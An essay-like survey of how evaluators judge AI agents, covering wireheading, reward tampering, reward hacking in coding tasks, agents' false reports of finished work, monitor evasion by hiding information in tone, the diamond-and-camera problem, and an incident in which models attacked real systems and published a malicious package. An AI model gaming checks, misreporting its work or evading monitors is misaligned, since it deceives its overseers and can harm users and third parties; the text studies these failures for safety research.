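A reward maximizer has an incentive to seize its reward channel, which Demski calls the easy problem of wireheading. Designers could penalize each form of tampering as they discovered it, but a capable agent would keep finding new ones. If the agent instead applies the function itself when it plans, it no longer has that incentive, and the penalties are unnecessary.

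The problem is harder when the function depends on what people want, because then nobody can write it down. Suppose the shop's rule is to keep the manager satisfied. The agent can leave the rule and the ledger alone, model the manager perfectly, and conclude that the easiest plan is to turn the manager into someone who is satisfied by anything. *value learners and wireheading* suggests testing such designs by asking whether the agent would expect to gain from pressing a magic button that rewrote human brains.

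In Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II*, a machine is taught to build bridges from labelled examples. If it learns to recognize bridge-building from camera images, it can meet its goal by playing a video in front of the camera. If it instead learns a physical model and applies the label to states of that model, it should reject even a video it has never seen before, because no bridge gets built. Demski adds that the machine can relearn the label from the original examples whenever its model changes, which would help with the (0.9, 0.1) problem.

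But the machine may learn the wrong concept. "The situations that people labelled as bridge-building when they trained this system" fits the examples at least as well as "bridge-building" does. More examples can't distinguish the two, because people label every example. Demski tentatively suggests asking people about invented cases, including worlds where nobody is around to label anything. The machine would then have to explain its models in terms people understand, which is itself a large problem.

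An agent that is unsure of its utility function can turn the easy problem into the hard one. Demski's example is a machine that must do whatever an ideal society would decide after long deliberation. It can't simulate that society, so it has to reason about what the society would conclude. In a shop, the equivalent rule might be "whatever the owner would decide after a year of studying the books". The agent realizes that such an owner would spend the year consulting a copy of the agent. The copy would give whatever advice the agent decides on, so the agent gains some control over the standard it is judged by without editing any files. It could settle on advice that makes the standard easy to meet. Demski suggests that the agent should ignore any influence its choices have on its estimate of its utility function and count only their effects on the real world. This resembles the agent in the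 third row of the grid table, which ignores how a new rule would change its behaviour.

### Whether trained agents seek reward at all

All of this concerns agents that choose by an explicit formula, and Turner thinks it gives a misleading picture of trained agents. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses reward when it can either get reward or finish its task, but not both. If its task is to eat pizza, it would skip the pizza to get the reward. Turner argues that training by reward won't generally produce such agents, because reward strengthens whatever thinking led to the rewarded action, and that thinking may have been about pizza rather than reward.

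Turner later added that the essay addresses policy-gradient training without a world model, as in PPO. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern has argued that reward is the target for a broad range of other reinforcement-learning algorithms. A program that searches ahead for high predicted reward is much closer to Dewey's first formula than a trained habit is.

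Demski conceded that the definition of an agent doesn't imply that it seeks control of its reward, but he worried that training can't penalize agents that do. A system that correctly identifies the source of its rewards will predict them at least as well as one that attributes them to diamonds, so no reward will ever be evidence against the first system's model. Turner answered that training doesn't select agents for predicting reward. An agent that came to value diamonds before it learned about its training might keep that value. Demski doubted that the order of learning matters so much in large neural networks, though he had low confidence in this and thought it might apply better to language models than to reinforcement learning.

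Experiments with language models in 2025 and 2026 support part of each view. Models interfere with the checks on their work. Some that METR tested in 2025 tried to raise their scores by changing the tests or the scoring code, and the OpenAI model that learned to exit programs before the tests ran avoided its evaluator altogether. More often, models find an unintended solution, such as writing the expected answers into a program. Everitt and colleagues would call that gaming a badly specified reward rather than tampering, because the scoring process works as built. Turner regards such behaviour as different from seeking reward for its own sake.

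If a planner has an explicit scoring step, a programmer can make it score the states it models by a current rule instead of by predicted reward. A language model trained by reward has no such step in its code to change. Asking the model to judge outcomes by what happened in the world may help, but its training determines whether it follows that instruction.

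## What an evaluator must know about what happened

A language model can judge a result by what happened in the world only if it can find out what happened. An agent's report and files show an evaluator what the agent wrote and made, but they may not show, for example, whether any customers bought anything. Designers can use a more capable evaluator or give the evaluator evidence that doesn't come from the agent.

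### Three evaluators for a sign-up page

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tried both. They had an agent edit a small web application, including its landing page, marketing copy and registration steps, to get as many visitors as possible to sign up. An evaluator accepted or rejected each edit. Accepted edits went live, and after a rejection the application reverted to the last accepted version. Each evaluator oversaw three runs of six edits.

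The visitors were simulated. A program measured four properties of the page: whether it clearly invited people to sign up, how much data it loaded, how many steps registration took and how long the text was. From these, the program calculated the probability that a visitor would sign up, then counted the sign-ups in a fixed group of visitors. The program used the same random numbers throughout a run, so the count could change only if the page did.

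The agent had no access to this program. The researchers ran the two in separate containers, on networks with no route between them. Before each run they placed a secret string on the simulator's network and confirmed that their own machine could fetch it and the agent couldn't. They also searched the agent's output for the string after every edit and never found it.

Only the evaluator differed between conditions. One evaluator accepted any edit that the agent reported as an improvement. Another was a stronger model than the agent, and it read the complete files, the changes, the agent's summary and its own past verdicts. Its instructions were to reject edits by default, and they included a warning that decorative additions could slow the page and reduce sign-ups. The last evaluator accepted an edit only if the simulated sign-ups rose.

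The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of its edits brought no gain.

| Evaluator | Edits accepted, of 18 | Accepted edits that brought no gain | Real improvements rejected | Sign-ups at best | Sign-ups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 18 | 56% | 0% | 95 | 77 |
| Stronger model reading everything | 9 | 44% | 38% | 100 | 87 |
| Measured sign-ups | 8 | 0% | 0% | 113 | 113 |

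The sign-up figures are averages over three runs, and the starting average was 33. The zeros in the last row follow from the acceptance rule, so they aren't findings. The informative row is the middle one, where the strong judge was much more selective than the agent but still made errors in both directions. Four of the nine edits it accepted made things worse, and it rejected three of the eight that helped.

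In one run, the self-reporting agent reported six edits in a row as improvements. The first three removed needless steps and added a clear invitation to sign up, which raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The next three added social-proof copy, an email box and a customer's testimonial. All three are standard marketing advice, but together they reduced sign-ups by 13.

The strong judge made similar mistakes. It approved a styled banner with a list of benefits, which reduced sign-ups by 23 because it made the page heavier. It also rejected two rewrites that would have gained 15 and 16 sign-ups, because it judged that they had broken some links.

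Park and Choi then gave the same evaluators a task whose success could be checked by reading the page. The page needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and between 40 and 80 words of copy. The strong judge made no mistakes, but half of the edits accepted on the agent's word alone still achieved nothing. On this evidence, a capable judge is enough when the work itself shows whether it succeeded, but the agent's word alone is not enough even then.

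### A missing measurement or a missing model

Park and Choi conclude that open-ended goals in the real world require an evaluator with its own access to the world. Their experiment supports a slightly narrower conclusion. The judge had the whole page and could have worked out all four properties that the simulator used, but it had no information about how strongly each one affected these visitors. With an accurate model of them, it could have calculated the right verdict without measuring anything.

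But plausible reasoning is a poor source for that model. Park and Choi cite research on online experiments in which, by some reports, about two-thirds of the ideas that experts found plausible failed to help or did harm. The judge also saw its earlier verdicts but not the results of those edits, so it had no way to improve. If it had seen the past counts, it might have needed fewer measurements later.

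The experiment was a pilot with one open-ended task, one agent model and one judge model. The size of the effect depends on the weights the researchers gave the four properties, and they claim only its direction. They also changed their definition of failure. Their draft plan counted an accepted edit as a failure only if sign-ups stayed exactly the same. Under that rule all three evaluators had a failure rate of zero, because the bad edits they accepted all did damage. The researchers disclosed that they changed the rule to count damage as failure, which is clearly sensible. The final sign-up figures are less reliable than the error rates, because the three runs with measured sign-ups ended anywhere from 92 to 130.

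Real measurements would also be noisier. Suppose an edit raises the true sign-up rate from 10% to 11%, and a company compares 1,000 visitors before the edit with 1,000 after it. The expected counts are 100 and 110 sign-ups, but the difference between the actual counts has a standard deviation of about 14. About a quarter of the time the count won't rise, and the evaluator will reject a real improvement. With 10,000 visitors on each side, that happens about 1% of the time. A company that can't wait for that many visitors may do better with a judge that combines the count with prior knowledge about web pages.

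A measurement can also leave out something that matters. When the agent removed the step that verified email addresses, sign-ups rose by 7, which counted as an improvement under the measuring evaluator's rule. The strong judge rightly rejected the edit because it would let in unverified accounts.

### Evidence that a judge has but doesn't use

A judge can also have the evidence and misread it. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied agents that say they have finished a task when the database shows otherwise. An airline's agent might tell a customer that a $686 refund is on its way when no refund exists. In 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with agents from eight model families, such false claims made up 45% of failures on airline tasks and 48% on retail tasks.

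Advani used several kinds of instruction to ask five models whether agents had completed their tasks. Advani then scored how well the models told false successes from real ones, on the scale used earlier for GPT-5's patch ratings, where guessing gets 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the best score, 0.64, when Advani removed the agent's closing message, and scored 0.58 with the message included. No judge scored above 0.63 when given the task's full requirements, which the agents never saw.

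The conversations included the responses from the company's systems, so Advani concludes that the judges had the information but didn't use it. They seem to have relied on tone instead. Among agents that had failed, judges rated those that openly admitted it as much less successful than those that confidently claimed success. This is dangerous in an evaluator because it penalizes honest agents.

A simple program that counted words and phrases did better than the judges, scoring about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. A company that could review only a tenth of the conversations would find 72% of the false successes with the program and 13% with the best judge. Unlike the judges, though, the program had learned from labelled examples of the same kind of conversation. Its score dropped to about 0.67 when it learned from airline tasks and was tested on retail ones, or the reverse. It doesn't look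 at the database either, so an agent that changed its phrasing could avoid detection.

Advani repeated the test on AppWorld, a set of tasks with simulated personal apps, where the best judge scored 0.54. This is weaker evidence than it appears because the judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task, and every run in the comparison had failed. A perfect judge would therefore have answered no each time and scored 0.5.

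These findings partly conflict with Park and Choi's account, in which the problem disappears once the judge can see the evidence. Their visible task had five requirements that a model could check one by one. A customer-service judge has to compare a long conversation with a set of rules and detect that something never happened. Advani's judges are also older models, and a current one might miss less in the same record.

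False success was far rarer on telephone-support tasks, where it made up 3% of failures. The simulated customer in these tasks could also operate and check the device, so may have noticed when a repair hadn't worked. However, Advani had only one setting of this kind and can't rule out other explanations.

Newer agents still overstate their work. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded to the wrong place, so the pull request the user wanted updated hadn't changed. An evaluator had to open the pull request to find the mistake, because all 225 tests would have passed again. Agents that supervise other agents can pass such errors along. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's acknowledgement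 that Claude Opus 5 sometimes relays claims from its subagents to users without checking them.

### When the work contains the evidence

Judges have done much better at spotting cheating in short programs. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents 154 difficult programming problems and files they could exploit. An agent could, for example, write the expected answers into its program or edit the tests. A judge then read the problem and the finished program.

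On problems with clear rules, the researchers found no errors by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 3.5, and one by GPT-5. The sample contained only 12 cases of cheating, and people checked only some of the submissions that had not been flagged as suspicious, so the judges may have missed some cheating. Hidden tests added little. Three of Claude Sonnet 4's programs passed every test, including the hidden ones, using shortcuts that don't solve the problem in general.

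Park and Choi think this supports their view, because a list of copied answers is visible in the program itself. The judges also had an easier question to answer, since a person can often see that a program cheats without knowing whether an honest-looking program is correct. Gabor and colleagues expect cheating to be harder to detect in large software projects with more complicated goals.

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team studied four kinds of verifier for training coding agents: tests, a judge that operates web pages, users, and an agent that inspects a whole project. The results show how much it matters what a verifier observes, but they can't be used to rank the verifiers, because the team used each on a different kind of task.

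Tests check only the finished code, so they can't distinguish an agent that fixed a bug from one that found the original fix online and copied it. One team added a monitor that examined the agent's commands, file edits and network use, and penalized suspicious shortcuts during training. Across three benchmarks, solutions that passed the tests using such shortcuts fell from 28.6% to 0.6% of attempts, and passes without them rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. But the same monitoring system supplied both the penalty and these figures, so any shortcut the agent learned to hide from it would count as honest work.

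For web pages, the team compared judges that saw only code or screenshots with one that watched a browser click, scroll and fill in forms. Agents trained against the code and screenshot judges learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. Agents trained against the interactive judge, which scored what the page did in use, didn't lengthen their code in this way. The team also had a model write four versions of each page and trained it on the versions the interactive judge preferred, which raised the model's score in a human evaluation from 78 to 84.

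Users know best what they wanted, but they usually don't say whether they got it. In more than half a million rounds of conversation with a coding assistant, excluding opening requests, 76.6% of users' replies were neutral, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive. A user who moves on to the next request may be satisfied or may not have checked the result yet.

For long projects with loosely specified goals, the team used an agent that explores the code and assesses it over several rounds. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a related design that breaks an agent's work into claims, runs a check on each and keeps the evidence. On 445 completed command-line tasks, this design was more accurate than the best judge that only read and scored the runs. In one case, the benchmark had accepted a program that broke a condition stated in the task, and the verifier produced a test that showed the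 violation. Anyone who doubts the verdict can run the test instead of deciding which judge to trust.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

A famous result in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, seems to settle how much an evaluator must know. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a regulator that responds to events in a system in order to keep the outcome steady. They measured steadiness by entropy,

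H(Z) = −Σ p(z) × log p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same and grows as outcomes become more varied. The best regulator is one that makes it as small as possible.

Suppose the shop learns each week's demand before it orders, and the outcome is the number of units left over. If the shop always orders 20, ten units are left over in 70% of weeks and none in the rest, so the outcome has an entropy of about 0.88 bits. If it orders exactly what customers want, nothing is ever left over and the entropy is zero.

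In Conant and Ashby's proof, the best regulator varies its response to an event only among actions that lead to the same outcome. Suppose that when demand is 10, the shop sometimes orders 10 and sometimes 20, and these orders have different outcomes. Shifting some probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one would lower the entropy, so the shop's policy can't be the best. When several actions lead to the same outcome, always using one of them is simpler and works just as well. The simplest best regulator therefore has one fixed response to each event. Conant and Ashby call it a model of the system because a fixed rule links its actions to the system's events.

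That definition of a model is very weak. A shop that forwarded its customers' orders straight to a supplier would meet it without making forecasts or keeping records. The theorem also covers only the simplest of the best regulators, as Conant and Ashby pointed out, although their title refers to every good one. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, note that John Baez and John Wentworth had pointed out this mismatch between the title and the proof in blog posts. They add that researchers have built many simulated creatures that do their tasks with no apparent model.

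Virgo and colleagues prove a different theorem that covers every good regulator. They call an agent a good regulator if there is some set of acceptable situations that the agent and its surroundings never leave once they are in it. An example is a thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 25 degrees. By their theorem, an observer can always interpret a good regulator's internal states as beliefs about its surroundings, and these beliefs change consistently as new information arrives. But the beliefs may be trivial, such as a permanent belief that the room is in the acceptable range, and they depend partly on how the observer chooses to describe the agent.

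Neither theorem shows that an evaluator needs a detailed model of the world. Conant and Ashby's regulator can respond differently to every event, so their proof assumes that it can tell the events apart, which is often the hard part for an evaluator. Their measure also does not depend on whether the steady outcome is good, so a shop that always had exactly ten units too many would get the best possible score, zero.

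In their example of a cow's temperature, a centre in the brain makes the body produce more heat only after the blood cools. Nerves in the skin detect cold air earlier, so the body can respond before its temperature drops. An evaluator that waits for results is like the centre in the brain. Park and Choi could simulate sign-ups before an edit went live, but a company with real customers has to show the new page to some of them before it can count sign-ups. If a bad result would be very harmful, the evaluator also needs evidence about its causes and a model good enough to interpret that evidence.

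### The diamond and the camera

Sometimes no evaluator could tell what happened from the evidence it has. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, describes an AI that operates a vault to protect a diamond. The owners watch through a camera. The AI predicts what the camera would show after each plan, and the owners favour plans whose predicted video looks good. The video looks the same whether a plan keeps thieves out or results in a thief taking the diamond and putting a picture of it in front of the camera.

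A situation s produces evidence e(s), and a rule V turns that evidence into a verdict. If e(safe) = e(stolen), then V(e(safe)) = V(e(stolen)), however sophisticated V is. If one in twenty of the plans with good-looking videos ends in theft, a judge who approves them all is right 95% of the time and misses every theft. Someone who understood the plan might foresee the theft, but the report assumes the plan is too complicated for people to follow. More cameras or a scale under the diamond would help until the AI found a plan that fooled those too. The false picture here deceives the people who judge the agent, whereas an agent with a delusion box falsifies its own observations.

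The AI itself may know the truth, because its world model probably has to represent the thief leaving with the diamond to predict the video accurately. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask how to train a "reporter", a component that reads the AI's internal states and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train it on cases where they know the answer. But in all those cases, an honest reporter, which says what the AI knows, gives the same answers as one that says what a person watching the video would believe. The two differ only in cases where people are wrong, and people can't label those cases correctly. Christiano and colleagues consider several training strategies and find none that is sure to produce the honest reporter.

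An evaluator that relies only on separate information may know less than the agent it judges, because the best evidence about an outcome may be inside the agent. Asking the agent does not replace that evidence, since the agent's answer could be false or based on what people expect to hear.

### Models that explained away the real world

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had plenty of evidence about their situation but drew, or at least stated, the wrong conclusions. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises in which they had to break into a fictional target and find a secret. They were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and they attacked real systems.

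Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed the outputs the model had received to separate copies of it, one at a time, the copies were much more likely to say that the outputs came from a real system. The copies hadn't read the instructions about a simulation, which may explain some of the difference. But Anthropic reran the model from points in the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

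An internal research model spent a long time testing whether its internet was real and decided it was a complete replica. When it later realized its mistake, it stopped at once, though in most reruns it kept attacking. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognized that its target was a real company, so more evidence of that wouldn't have helped. It assumed the exercise allowed the attack, and it was much less likely to proceed when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

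The outside judges had trouble too. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models kept saying they were in a simulation. It now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning. They caught the other incidents they were tested on but would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

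In OpenAI's programming experiment, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught far more cheating than one given only its actions. Reasoning can be valuable evidence about why an agent did something, but it is weak evidence about where the agent was or what it changed. Anyone could have found the package by looking on PyPI, whatever Mythos 5 had written about it.

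## What an evaluator must know to call an outcome good or bad

Even with a perfect record of what happened, an evaluator needs something to compare the outcome with before it can call it good or bad. Suppose the shop's evaluator knows for certain that the agent ordered 20 units and that 10 remained on Saturday, at a cost of 10. The week went badly compared with an order for 10 units, which would have cost nothing that week. It was also slightly worse than expected, since an order for 20 units costs 7 on average. But it went well compared with always ordering 10 units, which costs an average of 12 a week.

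Judging the outcome doesn't settle whether the agent made a good decision. Ordering 20 is the better decision, but an evaluator that failed an order whenever the other one would have been cheaper would fail it seven times in ten. Adding up the costs over many weeks corrects this only slowly. Over ten weeks, the small order has a 15% chance of being cheaper in total and a 23% chance of a tie. Over a year, it still has about a 6% chance of being cheaper.

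### Outcome bias

People judge decisions by their results even when they think they shouldn't. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) divides the relevant information into three classes. Actor information is what only the decision-maker knows when choosing. Judge information is what only the judge knows when evaluating, and it usually includes the outcome. Joint information is what both know. In the shop, a rumour the agent heard on Monday and never passed on would be actor information, Saturday's stock count would be judge information, and the usual pattern of demand would be joint information.

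An outcome can be fair evidence about a decision if the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. For example, when nobody outside knows what a space shuttle's managers knew about the risks, an accident is a reason to suspect that they decided badly, especially if they have a motive to hide what they knew. Outcomes can also improve later decisions, just as drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck teaches a player how many are red. To exclude these legitimate uses of outcomes, Baron and Hershey told their judges everything the decision-maker knew and asked about single decisions.

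In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One case concerned a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The physician's decision to operate received an average rating of 0.85 if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if the man died. Across 140 matched pairs of cases, students rated the decision higher after a success in 44% of pairs and higher after a failure in 9%. Baron and Hershey later asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count, and seven said no. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had given higher ratings after successes.

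Students might have doubted that they knew as much as a physician, so another experiment used gambles. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the choice to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Their ratings also depended on the result of a gamble he turned down. They rated taking the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300.

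The last experiment made the better decision lead to the worse result. Students imagined a classmate drawing a card from one of two decks. Each of them would get $20 if the card was red. Half the cards in one deck were red. The other was a "mystery deck", and nobody knew its proportion of red cards. In one version, the classmate drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the other deck. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the mystery deck has few red cards, but not after a red card. When the classmate won both times, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and one became less willing. When the classmate lost both times, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

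*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-operation case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one outcome. They rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. This gap was larger than in the original experiment, though the change of design makes the two hard to compare. The gap also appeared among the 44 people who said that outcomes shouldn't count. But most participants, unlike the students in 1988, thought that outcomes should count, so some may have understood "evaluate the decision" as a question about how it turned out.

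The effect may not extend to every kind of judgment. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not confirm a related finding that luck affects how ethical a decision seems.

These were experiments on people, but many automatic evaluators learn from people's ratings. If the raters see how each decision turned out, the evaluator could learn to reward luck.

### What a fair judgment of a decision requires

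For a single choice, the quality of a decision a can be written as

EU(a | I) − EU(b | I),

where I is what the decision-maker knew and b is the best alternative. For the large order this is −7 − (−12) = +5. To calculate it, an evaluator needs to know what information the agent had, what else it could have done, how likely each result was, and how good each result would have been.

The same order can be a good or bad decision depending on what the agent knew. If the agent had read on Monday that demand would certainly be 10, ordering 20 would be a bad decision, scoring −10 − 0 = −10, even though the order and the leftover stock would be the same as in an ordinary week. An agent can also be at fault for what it didn't know. Knowing demand in advance would save the shop 7 a week on average, so if the agent could have learned it from a phone call costing 1, not making the call was a mistake,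 even in a busy week when all 20 units sold.

An evaluator can use outcomes instead of probabilities to judge a decision if it knows what the alternative would have produced. The large order does 10 worse than the small one in an ordinary week and 40 better in a busy week. The average difference is 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × 40 = +5, which is the same answer. A comparison after a single week is therefore a noisy measure of the decision's quality, but the noise averages out over enough weeks.

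Often nobody knows what the alternative would have produced. When a patient has an operation, nobody can observe how that patient would have done without it. If a shop places a small order of stock, it may sell out whether 10 or 20 customers come, so unless somebody counts the people who left with nothing, the order will look right even when it was too small.

### Which action caused the result

When an agent has taken several actions, the evaluator also has to work out how much each one contributed, a problem called credit assignment. Suppose the shop's agent orders 20 units and puts a sign in the window, and all 20 sell. If 20 customers would have come anyway, the sign added no sales. If the sign raised demand from 10 to 20, the shop would have sold only 10 without it. The sales record is identical in both cases, so to tell them apart the evaluator needs either a model of the customers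 or sales data from weeks without a sign.

Even a perfect model doesn't settle how to divide credit between the actions. If the sign did raise demand, removing either the sign or the large order would have meant ten fewer sales. Each action therefore seems to deserve credit for ten sales, although together they added only ten.

Reinforcement learning assigns credit statistically by passing later rewards back to earlier actions over many attempts. This works without anyone understanding why an action helped, so it can also strengthen an early action whose only contribution was to make a later score easier to get.

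### Judging the steps or judging the result

An evaluator can instead judge each step by whether it makes sense. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) argues for building AI systems from steps that people can understand and check. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, even though they hadn't watched many similar telescopes unfold in space. Someone deciding whether to take iron supplements can likewise judge a literature review by how it searched for studies and which ones it excluded.

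One of Ought's reasons is that many important tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy decades ahead, don't produce outcomes in time to learn from them. Another is that a capable system trained on outcomes will eventually learn to make the measurements look good by any available means. But Ought concedes that training a whole system on its final results can almost always improve any single measure. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained that way replaced more structured ones.

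The case for judging steps by their outcomes is strongest where people can't reliably tell which steps are good. In Park and Choi's sign-up experiment, even a strong judge was often wrong about which edits would help. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An evaluator that approved only moves it understood would have rejected that move.

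Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a version of step-by-step judgment at Google DeepMind. Rohin Shah, who had criticised Turner's essays, is the senior author. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the action at step i to increase

rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T,

the sum of all the rewards from that step to the last. MONA trains it to increase only

rᵢ + Aᵢ,

where Aᵢ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action led to. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer expects to help.

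In one experiment, a Gemini model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and was rewarded for passing those tests. It was also rewarded for writing correct tests, but not for making them thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivially easy tests, such as ones that all had the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. Another training method, MONA, used the same rewards but didn't pass the program's score back to the test-writing step. With MONA, the model's measured reward was lower, but it wrote better programs.

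In another experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer perfectly. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It wrote that a Welsh applicant had a very low ratio of debt to income, and that an English applicant with identical finances had very little disposable income. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality didn't catch this. With MONA, changing the applicant's nationality made no difference to the decisions.

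The protection disappeared when approval depended on results. The researchers had a frozen copy of the model make a loan decision from each rewritten application, then set the application's approval by scoring that decision. The model again learned to hide nationality in the tone, this time for the copy to pick up. For the same reason, Farquhar and colleagues warn against a different group's 2025 proposal to show overseers the simulated consequences of an AI's actions. That proposal aims to stop an AI from telling users what they want to hear, a single-step problem that MONA doesn't solve.

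MONA has other drawbacks. An agent can still mislead the overseer about the step it is taking now, and it won't learn good strategies that nobody foresees. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, when they thought people could still notice and correct most cheating.

MONA also needs an overseer with good foresight. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined this in the third of the original test environments, a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. The agent can cheat by blocking a camera with a box and then pushing in two. In the original researchers' data, ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of runs. MONA with exact approval, calculated from the intended behaviour, led to no cheating and produced the intended behaviour in 99.9% of runs. Heath replaced the exact approval with a learned estimate. The best agent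 trained on it never cheated, but it showed the intended behaviour in only 11.9% of runs. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million originally, so the agent may have learned too little to do either. Whether learned approval is safe for a competent agent remains open.

### Why behaviour doesn't reveal the standard

All these judgments also need a standard. Somebody has to decide, for example, how much worse it is to be one unit short than to have one left over. One obvious approach is to infer what the owner wants from what the owner does.

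Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't settle this. They treat a person as a goal R, which scores actions in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a goal into behaviour π, so that p(R) = π. Now define an opposite planner, −p, that does with any goal what p would do with the reverse of that goal. Then

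(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

An owner who orders 20 units may be a good planner who wants low costs, or a perverse planner who wants high costs and always picks the worst way of getting them. Both would act the same way in every situation, so further observation can't distinguish them. Asking the owner doesn't help either, because speech is also behaviour, and a perverse planner would give the same answers as a good one.

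When theories fit the same facts, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. But the perverse explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, because it adds only two minus signs. Some useless explanations are probably simpler than both. One is that the owner's goal is to do exactly what the owner does, which makes every action perfectly rational. A realistic account needs a lot of detail to separate the owner's mistakes from the owner's wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last point but don't prove it, and their measure of simplicity depends on the programming language used for the descriptions.

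People infer one another's wishes, often with some agreement. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake, and that an evaluator needs some of these too. For example, people show outcome bias when they rate a decision lower because the patient died. The ratings alone don't show whether this is an error to correct or part of what people value, so an evaluator would need a normative assumption to decide. Participants in 1988 and 2023 gave different answers about which was right.

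### Values about things nobody observes

Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* describes a difficulty that remains even if the evaluator has the right assumptions and the people it learns from plan perfectly: people care about things they can't observe. Someone may want a friend who vanished ten years ago to be living happily, but never find out whether they are. People may also care about strangers whom none of their choices will affect, so those choices can't show how much they care.

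Wentworth imagines an AI that learns what people want by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. If one world contains a genocide in a distant country and the pictures don't show it, people will rank that world as highly as one without it. If some pictures show news reports of mass graves, people will rank those worlds low, but the AI may learn only that people want such things kept out of the news. If people rank the AI's actions instead, they have to predict what the actions would lead to, and they may lack the concepts to understand some of them, as a medieval villager would have with a plan for genetic engineering.

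Better evidence doesn't fully solve this. In the diamond and camera example, everyone agrees on what it means for the diamond to be there, and the difficulty is finding out whether it is. But people describe what they value using concepts from their own picture of the world, and an AI with a more accurate picture may have nothing that corresponds to those concepts. Wentworth's extreme case is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. The concept "tree" is more promising, because trees form a pattern that even a very different mind would find useful for making predictions. Wentworth knows of no general method for deciding which concepts match something real, or what they match.

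### Where a standard can come from

Written criteria are the easiest standard to inspect and correct. If the shop's owner writes down the two costs, anyone can check whether the evaluator applied them. But the writer has to think of everything that matters, and Park and Choi's rule omitted email verification. Written rules work best for narrow tasks, where the writer can anticipate most of the ways the task can go wrong.

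An evaluator that learns from human judgments can cover things that people recognise but can't define, such as a good backflip. It also learns people's mistakes and disagreements. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and people's reports of their own values depended on the order of the questions. The judgments reflect only what the judges could see or foresee, as with the hidden genocide. And an agent that optimises hard for a learned score will find the score's errors, as in the experiments with proxy reward models.

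A designer who isn't sure of the standard can give the evaluator several candidates and a probability for each. Suppose a missing unit costs the shop either 4 or 2, with probability q that it costs 4. The small order's expected cost is then 12q + 6(1 − q), and the large order costs 7 either way. The large order is better whenever q is above one-sixth, so the agent can often act well without knowing the true figure.

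This works because both candidate standards use the same units. If one measured money and another measured stress on staff, somebody would have to decide how much money a given amount of stress is worth. Multiplying one candidate's scores by ten would give it ten times the influence in the mixture. The right standard may also be missing from the list. The evaluator also needs assumptions about what counts as evidence for each candidate. If it gave equal weight to a goal and its opposite, the two would cancel and every action would score zero.

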